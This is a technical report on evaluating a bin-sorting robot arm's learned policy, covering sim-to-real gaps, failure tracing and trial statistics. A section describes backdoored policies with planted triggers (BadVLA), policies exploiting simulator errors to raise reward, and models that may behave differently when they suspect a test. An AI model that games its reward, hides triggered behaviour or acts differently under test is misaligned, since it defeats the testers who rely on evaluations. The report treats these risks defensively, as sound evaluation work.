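Simulation is most useful for choosing what to test physically. For example, the company might have 20 versions of its policy and enough time for 150 physical trials. Giving each version seven or eight physical trials would reveal little. The company could instead run 500 simulated trials of each version, use the results to select three, and run 50 physical trials of each in the guarded cell. This works even if the simulator predicts the wrong success rates, as long as it usually ranks good versions near the top.

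A poor simulator can lead a company to reject the best version of a policy before trying it on the robot. On the marker task, a company that trusted the simulator would have kept the version of π0.5 that succeeded in 20% of physical trials and discarded the one that succeeded in 60%. The company can reduce this risk by testing at least one version of each training type in the physical cell, along with one or two that scored badly in simulation. If a low scorer does well on the arm, the company has found a fault in its selection method. This takes some physical trials, but without them the company would never learn which versions it had wrongly rejected.

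Simulation can also help the company choose scenes for physical trials. Hickok trained one version of GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations and tested it on the arm, and trained another on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation. Over 906 matched trials, the first succeeded in 61% and the second in 45%. Because the policies differed, the gap does not measure the simulator's bias. But their success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across 15 combinations of task and object type, so the two versions mostly struggled under the same conditions. The company could use such a result to spend more of its physical trials on difficult objects. With familiar objects, most failures in both settings came from imprecise placement. But when both versions failed in the same matched trial, the type of failure was the same only 47% of the time, so the company could not use simulation to predict exactly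 how each physical trial will fail.

Some engineers would rather rely on physical trials alone. Their argument is strong, because every study described here uses the physical robot to judge the simulator. A physical trial includes the real cameras, motors, friction and glass, so engineers don't have to guess their properties. Simulated results are not an adequate substitute for physical trials in measuring how often the bin-sorting arm succeeds.

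Physical trials are few, so their results are imprecise. Galaxea 0.5 succeeded in 24 of 45 trials, which gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 67% for its success rate. Physical set-ups also change during testing. Hickok notes that one group testing policies on many low-cost arms reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore down during the evaluation. Some scenes, such as a hand trapped under a fast-moving arm, are too dangerous to test with a person.

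The success rate in the packing station's deployment claim should therefore come from the physical arm. The company can report the simulated rate next to it, with the number of paired trials and the size and direction of the bias. If the company changes the policy's training data, the simulator or the gripper, it should run new paired trials, because the old comparison may no longer apply.

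## Why good sandbox results fail on the physical robot

Paired trials can show that the bin-sorting arm succeeds less often than its simulation predicted, but not why. The company needs to know why because a more accurate friction value won't help an arm that misreads glare. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a force-sensing robot hand, names four causes: noisy perception, motors that differ from their models, inaccurately simulated contact, and situations the policy never encountered in training. At the packing station, uneven timing and the worker's reactions also matter.

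### Contact, friction and mass

A gripper that presses a jar from both sides with force N can lift it only if

2μN ≥ m(g + a)

where μ is the friction coefficient, m the jar's mass, g gravity and a the upward acceleration. As an illustration, lifting a 0.6 kg jar at 2 m/s² takes about 7.1 newtons. With a grip of 10 newtons and a simulated μ of 0.5, friction can supply 10 newtons and the jar stays put. If the real jar is wet and μ is 0.3, friction supplies only 6 newtons and the jar slides out. In the log, the arm follows its commands but the jar falls behind the rising gripper.

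Most simulators also treat objects as rigid. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, trained a two-armed robot to rotate a box. It succeeded in 93% of simulated trials and 82% of physical ones. They suggest the gap arises because real cardboard deforms and slips, whereas their simulator models it as rigid. They did not measure this effect, but a company that sorts cartons should take it seriously.

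Contact errors can also make a good policy fail in simulation. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a policy placed a can in a basket and the can shot out at 22 m/s, although the robot wasn't touching it. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, then removed the whole overlap in a single step. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained such an event. The sign of this error is a sudden jump in an object's speed that neither gravity nor the robot can explain.

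The same audit found that objects in another simulator could stick to an open gripper, which could make a failed grasp count as a success. A rule flagged this in 179 of 4,800 trials. The researchers checked 20 of the flagged clips by eye and found that 10 showed real sticking.

### Motor lag, backlash and wear

Gears have some free play, called *backlash*, so when a motor reverses, it turns a little before the joint moves. With half a degree of play in the shoulder and the arm extended to 0.8 metres, the gripper can be off by about 7 millimetres. In the log, backlash appears as an error that changes sign with the direction of movement, but only if a sensor measures the joint itself and not just the motor.

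Wear increases mechanical play over weeks, while heat can weaken a motor within an hour. An error that grows during a session and disappears after a break therefore suggests heat. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a low-cost walking robot, describes overheating as difficult to model and warns that the robot's cheaper plastic-geared motors wear out and overheat more easily than the metal-geared ones.

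Motors also respond late. In the physics-simulator recordings that Joyjeet Singh (2026) examined in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the joints lagged 80 milliseconds behind their commands. That figure doesn't measure a real motor, but an arm moving at 0.5 m/s with the same lag would be 4 cm behind its commanded position. An engineer can measure the lag by shifting the curve of commanded positions along the time axis until it best matches the measured positions.

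### Late or uneven timing

A constant lag is easier to handle than a varying one, because a policy can learn to aim ahead by a fixed amount. If the delay between image and movement is usually 0.1 seconds but sometimes 0.3, the same command can take effect on time in one trial and 0.2 seconds late in the next, when a robot moving at 0.5 m/s has travelled another 10 cm. A simulator with a fixed delay won't reproduce this variation. Engineers can check for it by plotting the age of the camera image behind each logged command and seeing whether failures coincide with the oldest images.

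Test software can introduce timing errors too. Joyjeet Singh found that the published evaluation code for the walking robot's simulator fed in every command one step (20 milliseconds) late, although the training code paired commands and states correctly. A row of commands that were all exactly zero, left over from a reset, helped establish which command belonged to which state.

### Cameras and lighting

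A policy responds to pixels, so a shadow or a slightly different white balance can change its command even if every object is in the right place. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, published in June 2026, compared five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a physical arm. When blur, contrast and lighting changed, the ranking of the policies in one simulator, VLA-Arena, had a rank correlation of zero with their ranking on the arm. The policy π0-FAST came second in the simulator and last on the arm. When only the wording of the instructions changed, the two rankings matched exactly.

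The company can test whether the simulator's visual appearance changes the policy's commands without moving the arm. An engineer takes a stored image from the robot's camera, puts everything in the simulated scene in the same position and renders the same view. The policy then receives each image with the same instruction, joint readings and random seed. If the two commands differ, appearance alone is responsible for the difference.

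### People who react to the robot

Unlike the dummy hand, a worker responds to what the arm does. If the arm slows when a hand comes near, the worker may take this as an invitation to reach further in, so the next camera image shows a hand where no test put one. The two behaviours would be dangerous only in combination.

This cause can appear gradually in the logs of a field trial. For example, the time between the arm's pause and the worker's reach might shrink from 1.5 seconds in the first week to 0.4 in the fourth. It also limits what engineers can learn from recordings. If they test a new version of the policy against a recording of the worker's hand, the hand cannot respond to the arm's new path, so the replay becomes unrealistic as soon as the arm leaves its old path.

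### Conditions that nobody sampled

Some failures happen because the tests never included the condition that caused them. *A Practical Recipe* measured how much four kinds of change hurt each policy, on a scale from 0 (least damaging) to 1 (most damaging). The table gives the averages for the robot and two of the simulators.

| Change | Physical robot | REALM | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
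| Objects moved | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Appearance changed | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most on the physical robot. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on moved objects first and underestimated this larger problem. The scale does not show how large each drop was, so it is useful only for setting priorities.

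To find failures caused by untested conditions, the company can compare the objects, light and hand movements logged for each failed trial with those in its trial plan. If the robot failed on a jar shape that no test included, the company needs new trials more than a better simulator.

### Policies that exploit simulator errors

Training that rewards success in simulation favours any behaviour that raises the score, even if it works only because the simulation is wrong. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, simulated agents learned to "surf" on top of obstacles. Lupu and colleagues saw a walking policy earn reward in simulation by jittering the robot's feet, which did not work on the physical robot.

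*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019; journal version 2020), by Kadian, Truong and colleagues, is the classic measurement of this problem. It tested nine navigation policies that had to drive to a given point using camera images. Kadian's team scanned a laboratory room in three layouts of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into a simulator called Habitat. Each policy drove five routes in each layout, three times in simulation and three times on a small wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs. The physical runs took 40.5 hours.

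In simulation, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time. On the robot, success rates varied widely, and their correlation with the simulated rates was only 0.18.

Much of the trouble came from one setting. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as video games often do. The physical robot's bump sensors made it stop. Sliding also distorted the efficiency score, SPL (success weighted by path length):

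SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the distance travelled. Habitat measured each slide as a straight line between its end points, even if that line passed through the wall. Policies could therefore cut corners through obstacles and get credit for short routes.

Kadian and colleagues then searched over 22 simulator settings, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of movement noise, without changing the policies. The best setting had no sliding and no noise. The original setting also had no noise, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding.

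| Agreement with the robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

In the published scores, the average gap between simulated and real SPL also fell from 0.14 to 0.05. But the correlation of 0.844 is based on only nine policies, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.41 to 0.97.

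Allowing sliding after collisions in the test raised scores even for policies that had no chance to learn to rely on it, so learned exploitation was only part of the problem. SPL rose by an average of 0.13 for the six policies trained without sliding and 0.20 for the three trained with it.

Later researchers built on these results. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) switched sliding off because of this finding. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) found that navigation policies for a four-legged robot transferred better from a simple simulator, which did not model the legs' physics, than from a detailed one. The simple simulator also ran faster, so policies trained in it got more practice.

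Joyjeet Singh's audit suggests that the problem persists in learned simulators. Singh tested 18 fine-tuned copies of a published simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Prediction error is an average over recorded movements, while training can push a policy toward movements that the model predicts badly. The audit used a hand-built physics model in place of a real robot, and Singh hasn't tested the policies on hardware.

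The bin-sorting policy learned from human demonstrations rather than from a simulated reward. But engineers who always keep the version with the highest simulated score can select for the same kind of exploit. They should watch some of the best-scoring trials as well as the failures. If a jar rises beside an open gripper or an arm slides along a bin's wall, the simulator has a fault, and they should fix it and recalculate the score.

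### Behaviour behind a trigger

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone plants in a policy during training and that appears only when a particular cue, the *trigger*, is present. The trigger could be an object in view or a phrase in the instruction. Singh and colleagues' work on AI sandboxes cites BadVLA, an attack that made VLAs deviate from their task when a trigger appeared, though they still performed well without it.

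Ordinary trials are unlikely to expose a trigger. If a trigger appears in one scene in 10,000, 200 random trials have about a 2% chance of including it. If the trigger is an object the testers don't own, the chance is zero. The company should find out who supplied the weights and the training data, and place many irrelevant objects in its test scenes. It also needs the independent speed and force limits, which work whether or not anyone finds the trigger.

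A policy might also behave well in the sandbox only because it detects a test. Jain and colleagues' hybrid test with real dynamics showed that policies respond to the difference between simulated and real images. This makes a test less accurate, but it isn't evidence that a policy recognises tests or hides anything. BadVLA shows that people can train a VLA to change its behaviour on a cue, which could in principle be a fence or a dummy hand. It does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour.

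I think a policy that only imitates demonstrations is unlikely to be deliberately concealing its behavior, since nothing in its training rewards it for passing tests. Concealment is a greater concern if a large language model plans the robot's actions, because some language models have written in their reasoning that they suspected they were being tested. In either case, the company can run the same scenes with and without the visible signs of testing and compare the results.

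### Tracing one failure to its cause

Suppose the arm drops a jar in the guarded cell after carrying it safely in simulation. The engineers can look for the cause in five steps.

1. They replay a simulated trial in the simulator and check that it repeats exactly. Otherwise, they can't attribute later differences to their own changes.
2. They set the simulator to the physical trial's starting state and feed it the logged motor commands at the logged times. The policy plays no part, so camera images cannot affect the result.
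3. They run the same commands on the physical arm several times to measure how much it varies by itself.
4. They find the first moment at which the simulated and physical trials differ by more than that variation.
5. They change one simulator parameter at a time and repeat the replay.

The table gives illustrative differences between the two trials. The physical arm's own variation is 2 mm.

| Time | Event | Difference in gripper position | Difference in jar position |
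|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Arm approaches | 0.6 mm | 0 mm |
| 4.3 s | Fingers close | 0.8 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 4.6 s | Lift begins | 0.9 mm | 4 mm |
| 5.1 s | Jar slides | 1.0 mm | 31 mm |

The first meaningful difference between the replay and the physical run appears in the jar at 4.6 seconds, while the gripper still matches. This suggests a problem with the grip rather than the joint motors or timing. If the gripper had drifted before it touched anything, the engineers would suspect lag or backlash. If the replay had matched throughout and the jar had dropped in both, the simulator's physics would be sound for this trial, and the engineers would instead compare the policy's responses to real and rendered images.

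Finding one parameter change that reproduces a failure may not identify its cause. In the earlier friction formula, lowering μ from 0.5 to 0.3 makes the jar slip, but so does lowering the grip from 10 newtons to 6, because either change reduces friction to 6 newtons. A jar heavier than about 0.85 kg would slip too. Weighing the jar on a kitchen scale can rule out excess mass, and closing the fingers on a force sensor distinguishes a weak grip from low μ. *Tacinf* (2026) similarly compares fingertip forces in simulation and on a robot.

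Zhou, Wu and colleagues used exact replays to find out what sent cans flying in their simulation. They recorded the commands at every physics step and always replayed from the beginning, because PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly once objects touch. They then introduced one change 0.1 seconds before the fault, because introducing it at the first step also altered outcomes that the fault had not caused.

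Their results show why a change that rescues a failed trial doesn't prove what caused the failure. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects turned 18 of 21 failures into successes, but making the can ten times heavier rescued 14, and giving the solver more iterations rescued 12. The cans' speeds were more informative. The median peak was 1.4 m/s with the limit, 3.7 m/s with the heavier can and 11.2 m/s with more iterations. The researchers confirmed the cause by feeding the recorded positions to the collision code outside the simulator. The code returned all 20 false contacts they checked, and none after they lowered a numerical threshold.

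### Repairs and their limits

*System identification* means fitting the simulator's parameters θ to measurements from the robot. Engineers usually look for the values that minimise

Σ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t, θ)‖²

the squared difference between real and simulated motion, summed over time. This works well for a joint's friction or lag. But a fit can give the right motion for the wrong reason, as with the jar's friction and grip force. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, suggests that a fitted simulator is reliable only near the movements used to fit it, although its experiments do not prove this. Morgenstein (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, adds that values fitted for one simulator may not suit another, because each computes physics in its own way.

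In *domain randomisation*, engineers train the policy under many values of friction, mass, lighting or camera position, so that it cannot depend on one of them being right. But varying the friction of rigid boxes still never exposes the policy to a box that bends. *ConCent* (2026) reports that both system identification and randomisation often fail for tasks with a lot of contact. Some methods use physical trials to move the ranges closer to reality, but this helps only if the simulator models the relevant effect.

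Randomisation that helps training can make simulated tests less predictive of a robot's performance. In Kadian and colleagues' study, policies trained with twice as much movement noise did better on the robot with all three types of visual input, but simulator results predicted the robot's results best when the simulator had no movement noise.

*Scene calibration* matches the simulated geometry, cameras and lights to the real station. Even small defects can matter, as when Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles in their room scans and the correlation between simulated and real results fell by 23%. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) argues that only physical trials can show whether such matching was worthwhile. Replacing a lamp at the real station also makes the calibration out of date.

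*Co-training* mixes real and simulated images in the training data so that the policy learns to act the same way on both. Wang and colleagues trained policies on mixtures ranging from only real demonstrations to only demonstrations recorded in their video world model, and all the policies performed about equally well. But a simulator's results can be badly wrong for policies trained in it, so a co-trained policy still needs its own physical trials.

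### What the June 2026 recipe gained

*A Practical Recipe* measured the effects of two of these choices. The researchers ran 20 simulated and five physical trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change, for a total of 12,915 trials.

Agreement between simulated and physical results varied by simulator. Averaged over the types of change that each simulator supported, the rank correlation between the two was 0.400 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM. The researchers attribute the differences to the simulators' realism, not to mismatched objects. When they replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, the policies' success rates changed but their ranking did not.

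The second was light fine-tuning. The researchers trained each policy briefly on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM, then repeated the simulated tests.

| Agreement with the robot | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of policies | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| Pearson correlation of policies | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Average error in the 0-to-1 damage scores | 0.110 | 0.041 |

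Tuning on five demonstrations per task improved several measures, and ten gave the best overall agreement. With 20, simulator predictions of the effects of different changes were less accurate than with no tuning. The researchers think this happened because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. Tuning also lowered some policies' success rates, which is acceptable if the aim is a better prediction rather than a higher score.

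With five policies, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation by 0.1, so the average improvement of 0.175 is equivalent to less than two such swaps per ranking. Each physical success rate comes from at most 45 trials. The researchers compared amounts of tuning on one robot type and one set of tasks, so ten demonstrations may be too many or too few for the bin-sorting arm.

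A repair that works on one task can fail on another, even in the same simulator. When Zhou, Wu and colleagues kept their speed limit on for whole trials, one policy's success rate at placing other objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. Lowering the faulty threshold worked better. The same policy then succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials on the five container tasks, up from 89, and its results on 39 other tasks barely changed (719 successes in 780 trials, compared with 721). After correcting the friction of wet jars, the company should therefore include dry jars, cartons and more than one version of the policy in its new paired trials.

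## How many trials a claim needs, and how simulated and physical trials combine

The company will have time for only a limited number of new paired trials. According to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, physical evaluations usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting, because people have to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. For example, *XPACE* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot, ran 20 trials per task for each method.

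### What 20 trials show

Suppose the bin-sorting arm succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 90%, but its true rate could be quite different. A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The lower limit of the exact interval is the true rate at which 18 or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 18 or fewer would. Here the limits are about 68% and 99%, so an arm that fails in almost a third of its trials could have produced this result.

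With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the width takes about four times as many trials.

### When no trial fails

For a safety claim, the company hopes to see no failures at all, such as a blow to the dummy hand above the force limit. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

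p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For example, after 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The table assumes one minute per trial, including the reset, an illustrative figure for the bin-sorting arm.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
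| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 50,000 hours |

At eight hours a day, 500 hours of testing would take about three months of working days. Even that might not be enough, because if the worker reaches into the tray 1,000 times a shift, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per reach means an average of one hard blow every ten shifts. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take almost six years of continuous testing with one arm.

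With one failure, the company would need about 473 trials in total, instead of 299, to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Even an arm with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 300 trials without a failure.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the classic calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not rely on test driving alone.

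The company has the same problem with rare injuries, so it should not try to prove by counting trials that the policy almost never hits a hand. It can instead limit the arm's speed and force so that a blow is unlikely to injure anyone, and measure those limits directly. Counting works better for common failures, such as putting jars in the wrong bin.

### Comparing two policies

Comparing two versions of the policy takes more trials than one might expect, because both scores vary by chance. If both versions succeed 80% of the time and each gets 20 trials, their scores will differ by four or more successes about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs roughly

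n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials of each version. Telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 trials of each, and telling 80% from 85% takes about 900.

An ordinary significance test loses its error guarantee if testers check the scores as they come in, stop when one version looks clearly better, and otherwise run more trials. Each check is another chance to catch one version during a lucky streak, and stopping then leaves no later trials to offset it. With ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the risk of a false alarm is about 19%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues repeated a common test after every trial in computer-generated comparisons, and its false-alarm rate also exceeded the 5% limit.

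A *sequential test* accounts for repeated checks of the results during the trials. In STEP, which Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2025, the testers choose a maximum number of trials and a total risk of a false verdict. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the possible stopping points, so with a 5% risk and at most 50 trials, each stopping point adds 0.1 percentage points. Before the trials begin, a computer calculates which pairs of scores justify stopping at each point.

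Large differences between policies take fewer trials to detect than small ones. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and the sequential methods in the study would have settled the comparison after 17 to 23 trials of each. But when two VLAs succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials at putting a carrot on a plate, none of the methods could establish which was better, so those trials would not support a company's claim that the second was.

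### A running score of the evidence

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a newer sequential test, N-SCORE, which also works with partial credit. It keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the testers update it:

X_new = X_old × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, ξ is the size of the stake, and all three are between 0 and 1. The testers may adjust ξ after each pair, but must set it before they see the next one. They declare the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20.

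Suppose ξ stays at 0.5. Each time version 12 succeeds and version 11 fails, X grows by half. The opposite result halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins in a row take X to 25.6, which is enough to stop. With one loss, version 12 needs ten wins.

If version 12 is no better than version 11, the multiplier averages at most 1, so X behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game. Someone who starts such a game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The testers can therefore check X after every trial without exceeding that 5% limit.

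Partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies because it distinguishes a policy that nearly finishes from one that never moves. Snyder and colleagues replayed comparisons of two policies on five physical tasks, with 500 planned trials in total. N-SCORE needed 286 trials when using partial credit, while STEP needed 376 using only success or failure. But a policy that makes more progress on average may not finish more often, so a claim about correctly sorted jars still needs a comparison of complete successes.

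The threshold must also rise if the company compares several policies. Four policies form six pairs, and a simple correction gives each pair a sixth of the total risk, which raises the threshold from 20 to 120. N-SCORE used a correction of this kind to distinguish between four policies in RoboArena, the shared testing network, using 1,419 of their recorded trials.

### Weighting scenes by how often they occur

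*Importance sampling* corrects the inflated collision rate from a failure search by giving each trial a weight. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, give the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if trial i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that scene xᵢ occurs at the station, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the testers chose it. In this illustrative example, half of the 1,000 trials use a scene that makes up 1% of normal work.

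| When the hand arrives | Share at station | Share in test | Weight | Trials | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the grasp | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 20 |
| At another time | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 |

The raw collision rate is 2%, but the weighted estimate is 20 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. If the testers had copied the station's normal mix, they would have expected only ten scenes with a hand arriving during the grasp, and they would probably have seen no collisions.

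This estimate is less certain than it looks. A single collision in the common scenes would have added 1.98/1,000, raising the estimate to about 1 in 420. By the earlier bound, 500 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6% in those scenes, which is 15 times the overall estimate. The company should therefore also run many trials in common scenes, unless it has another reason to believe they are safe.

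The estimate also depends on how often each scene is assumed to occur. Suppose the 1% comes from a video in which the hand arrived at that moment in 10 of 1,000 reaches. The exact 95% interval for that share is about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the rare scene could contribute from about 1 collision in 5,200 reaches to 1 in 1,400. If the worker gets used to the arm and starts reaching in early, the share might rise to 5%, which would raise the scene's contribution to 1 in 500. The estimate omits collisions in any scene the testers never run, however often that scene occurs at the station.

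Weighting simulated trials does not correct errors in the simulator's physics. Mahboob and colleagues note that in robotics the weighted trials are usually physical, and that the simulator mainly helps testers decide which scenes to run more often.

### Combining the two kinds of trial with SureSim

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that uses a few physical trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. SureSim treats the simulated results as predictions and applies *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements.

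The basic estimate is

average simulated score in N extra scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) in n paired scenes

The second term is called the *rectifier*. If the simulator scores the policy 20 points too high everywhere, the paired differences average −20 points and cancel the error. A poor simulator makes the interval wider, but the interval still contains the true average at the stated rate, provided the scenes are drawn independently from the conditions the claim covers.

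The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They reproduced the robot arm, its cameras and the table in a physics simulator. For the extra simulated trials, they used more than 2,100 objects from an existing library. They tested a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and a version of the VLA π0 trained with seven objects. They scored each trial on the physical robot 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on how much of the task the robot completed.

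Each analysis used 60 paired results, and the researchers repeated it with 100 random selections from their data. For the diffusion policy, the average score was 0.246 on the robot, 0.188 for the same objects in simulation and 0.174 for the extra objects in simulation. The estimate is therefore

0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232

This is an average partial score, so it does not mean 23% of trials succeeded. The main version of SureSim averages all the simulated scores, including the paired ones, which changes the result only to 0.233.

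The benefit depended on the correlation between real and simulated scores.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | about 0 | none |

For the diffusion policy, adding 700 simulated objects reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Because width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, matching that reduction with physical trials alone would take 60 × (0.187/0.16)² ≈ 82 trials instead of the 60 paired results, which agrees with the reported saving.

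Each result for the diffusion policy was an average over five starting positions, so 60 results required 300 runs of the arm. Saving 22 results avoids about 110 more runs. This is worthwhile for a company that already has a calibrated simulator, but it hardly justifies building one, because the bin-sorting arm could do 110 runs in two hours at a minute per run.

The case where simulation saved no physical trials matters most for a policy that is nearly ready for release. Without the hardest starting position, π0 averaged 0.983 on the robot. It failed so rarely that the simulator had little variation to predict, and the simulator's errors only added noise.

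### Why more simulation stops helping

Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, give a formula for the variance of this kind of estimate. For the basic version of SureSim, it is

variance = Var(simulated score)/N + Var(real score − simulated score)/n

More simulation increases N and shrinks the first term, but leaves the second unchanged. In the diffusion experiment, the differences had a variance of 0.054, so with 60 pairs the second term was 0.0009. Assuming the simulated scores had a variance of 0.07, 100 extra simulated objects would give a total of 0.0016, and 700 would give 0.0010. Adding more than 700 could reduce the total by at most another 0.0001. The 60 physical trials alone, with a variance of 0.104, would give 0.0017.

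Simulation can therefore help only if the differences vary less than the real scores. In the low-correlation case, the differences had a higher variance (0.029) than the real scores (0.014).

To lower the floor, the company needs more pairs or better agreement within each pair. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in the simulated and real trials. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a 2 cm square around it, so that one lucky or unlucky simulated grasp would not affect the result too much.

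### Whether the simulated objects match the real ones

SureSim's guarantee requires the paired and extra scenes to be random draws from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this requirement because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They used their 120 objects as an approximation and removed library objects that had no real counterpart in category or shape.

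If the real objects and the library objects come from the same distribution, a policy should score about equally well on both in simulation. The diffusion policy's published average was 0.188 on copies of the real objects and 0.174 on the library objects. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 on the copies and 0.772 on the library objects.

The gap of 0.048 for π0 may be partly chance, but all of it carries over into the estimate. On the robot, π0 averaged 0.825, so the paired difference is only 0.005 and the basic estimate is 0.772 + 0.005 = 0.777. If the library objects are harder to pick up, this estimate is about five points too low for the kind of objects the researchers tested physically. The rectifier cannot remove the error because it compares the simulator with the robot only on the paired objects.

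The company can avoid this problem because it knows its stock. If it sells 800 products, it could model all of them, choose 60 at random for physical trials and use the rest for the extra simulated trials. It should choose products in proportion to how often they reach the tray, because a claim about daily work depends more on a popular jar than on one that sells twice a year.

### Methods that need no pairs

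Pairing can be expensive, and it is impossible if nobody can reproduce the real scene in simulation. Luo and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict real scores, using data from simulators, other robots or earlier policy versions. They correct its average prediction with new physical trials that the network did not train on. In their tests on driving and robot arms, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. The company could use this method to help evaluate version 12 with old trials of version 11. But the estimate is unbiased only if the new trials, and the scenes over which the predictions are averaged, come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

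Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, apply the gambling idea behind N-SCORE to a single policy. Their algorithm bets against every possible success rate μ and updates its winnings after each physical trial:

M_new = M_old × [1 + λ(y − μ)]

Here y is the result and λ is the stake, which the algorithm sets before the trial from the predictions of several simulators. When the winnings against a candidate rate reach 20, the algorithm rules that rate out. For a candidate of 50% and a stake of 1, each success multiplies the winnings by 1.5, so eight successes in a row are enough to rule it out. Accurate predictions lead to better bets, which narrow the interval faster. Even if the predictions are poor and the testers check the results after every trial, the true rate has at most a 5% chance of being ruled out.

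Chen and Weng report intervals that are on average 51.6% narrower than those of the other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. These averages leave out SureSim, which Chen and Weng could apply in only one of their experiments, so the averages do not show which method would suit the bin-sorting arm better.

A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true value at the stated rate. Badithela and colleagues tested an older method of combining simulated and physical trials on artificial data with a known average. As they added more simulated results, the method's intervals missed that average too often. The company should choose its method before the trials, because picking the narrowest of several intervals afterwards would favour overconfident methods.

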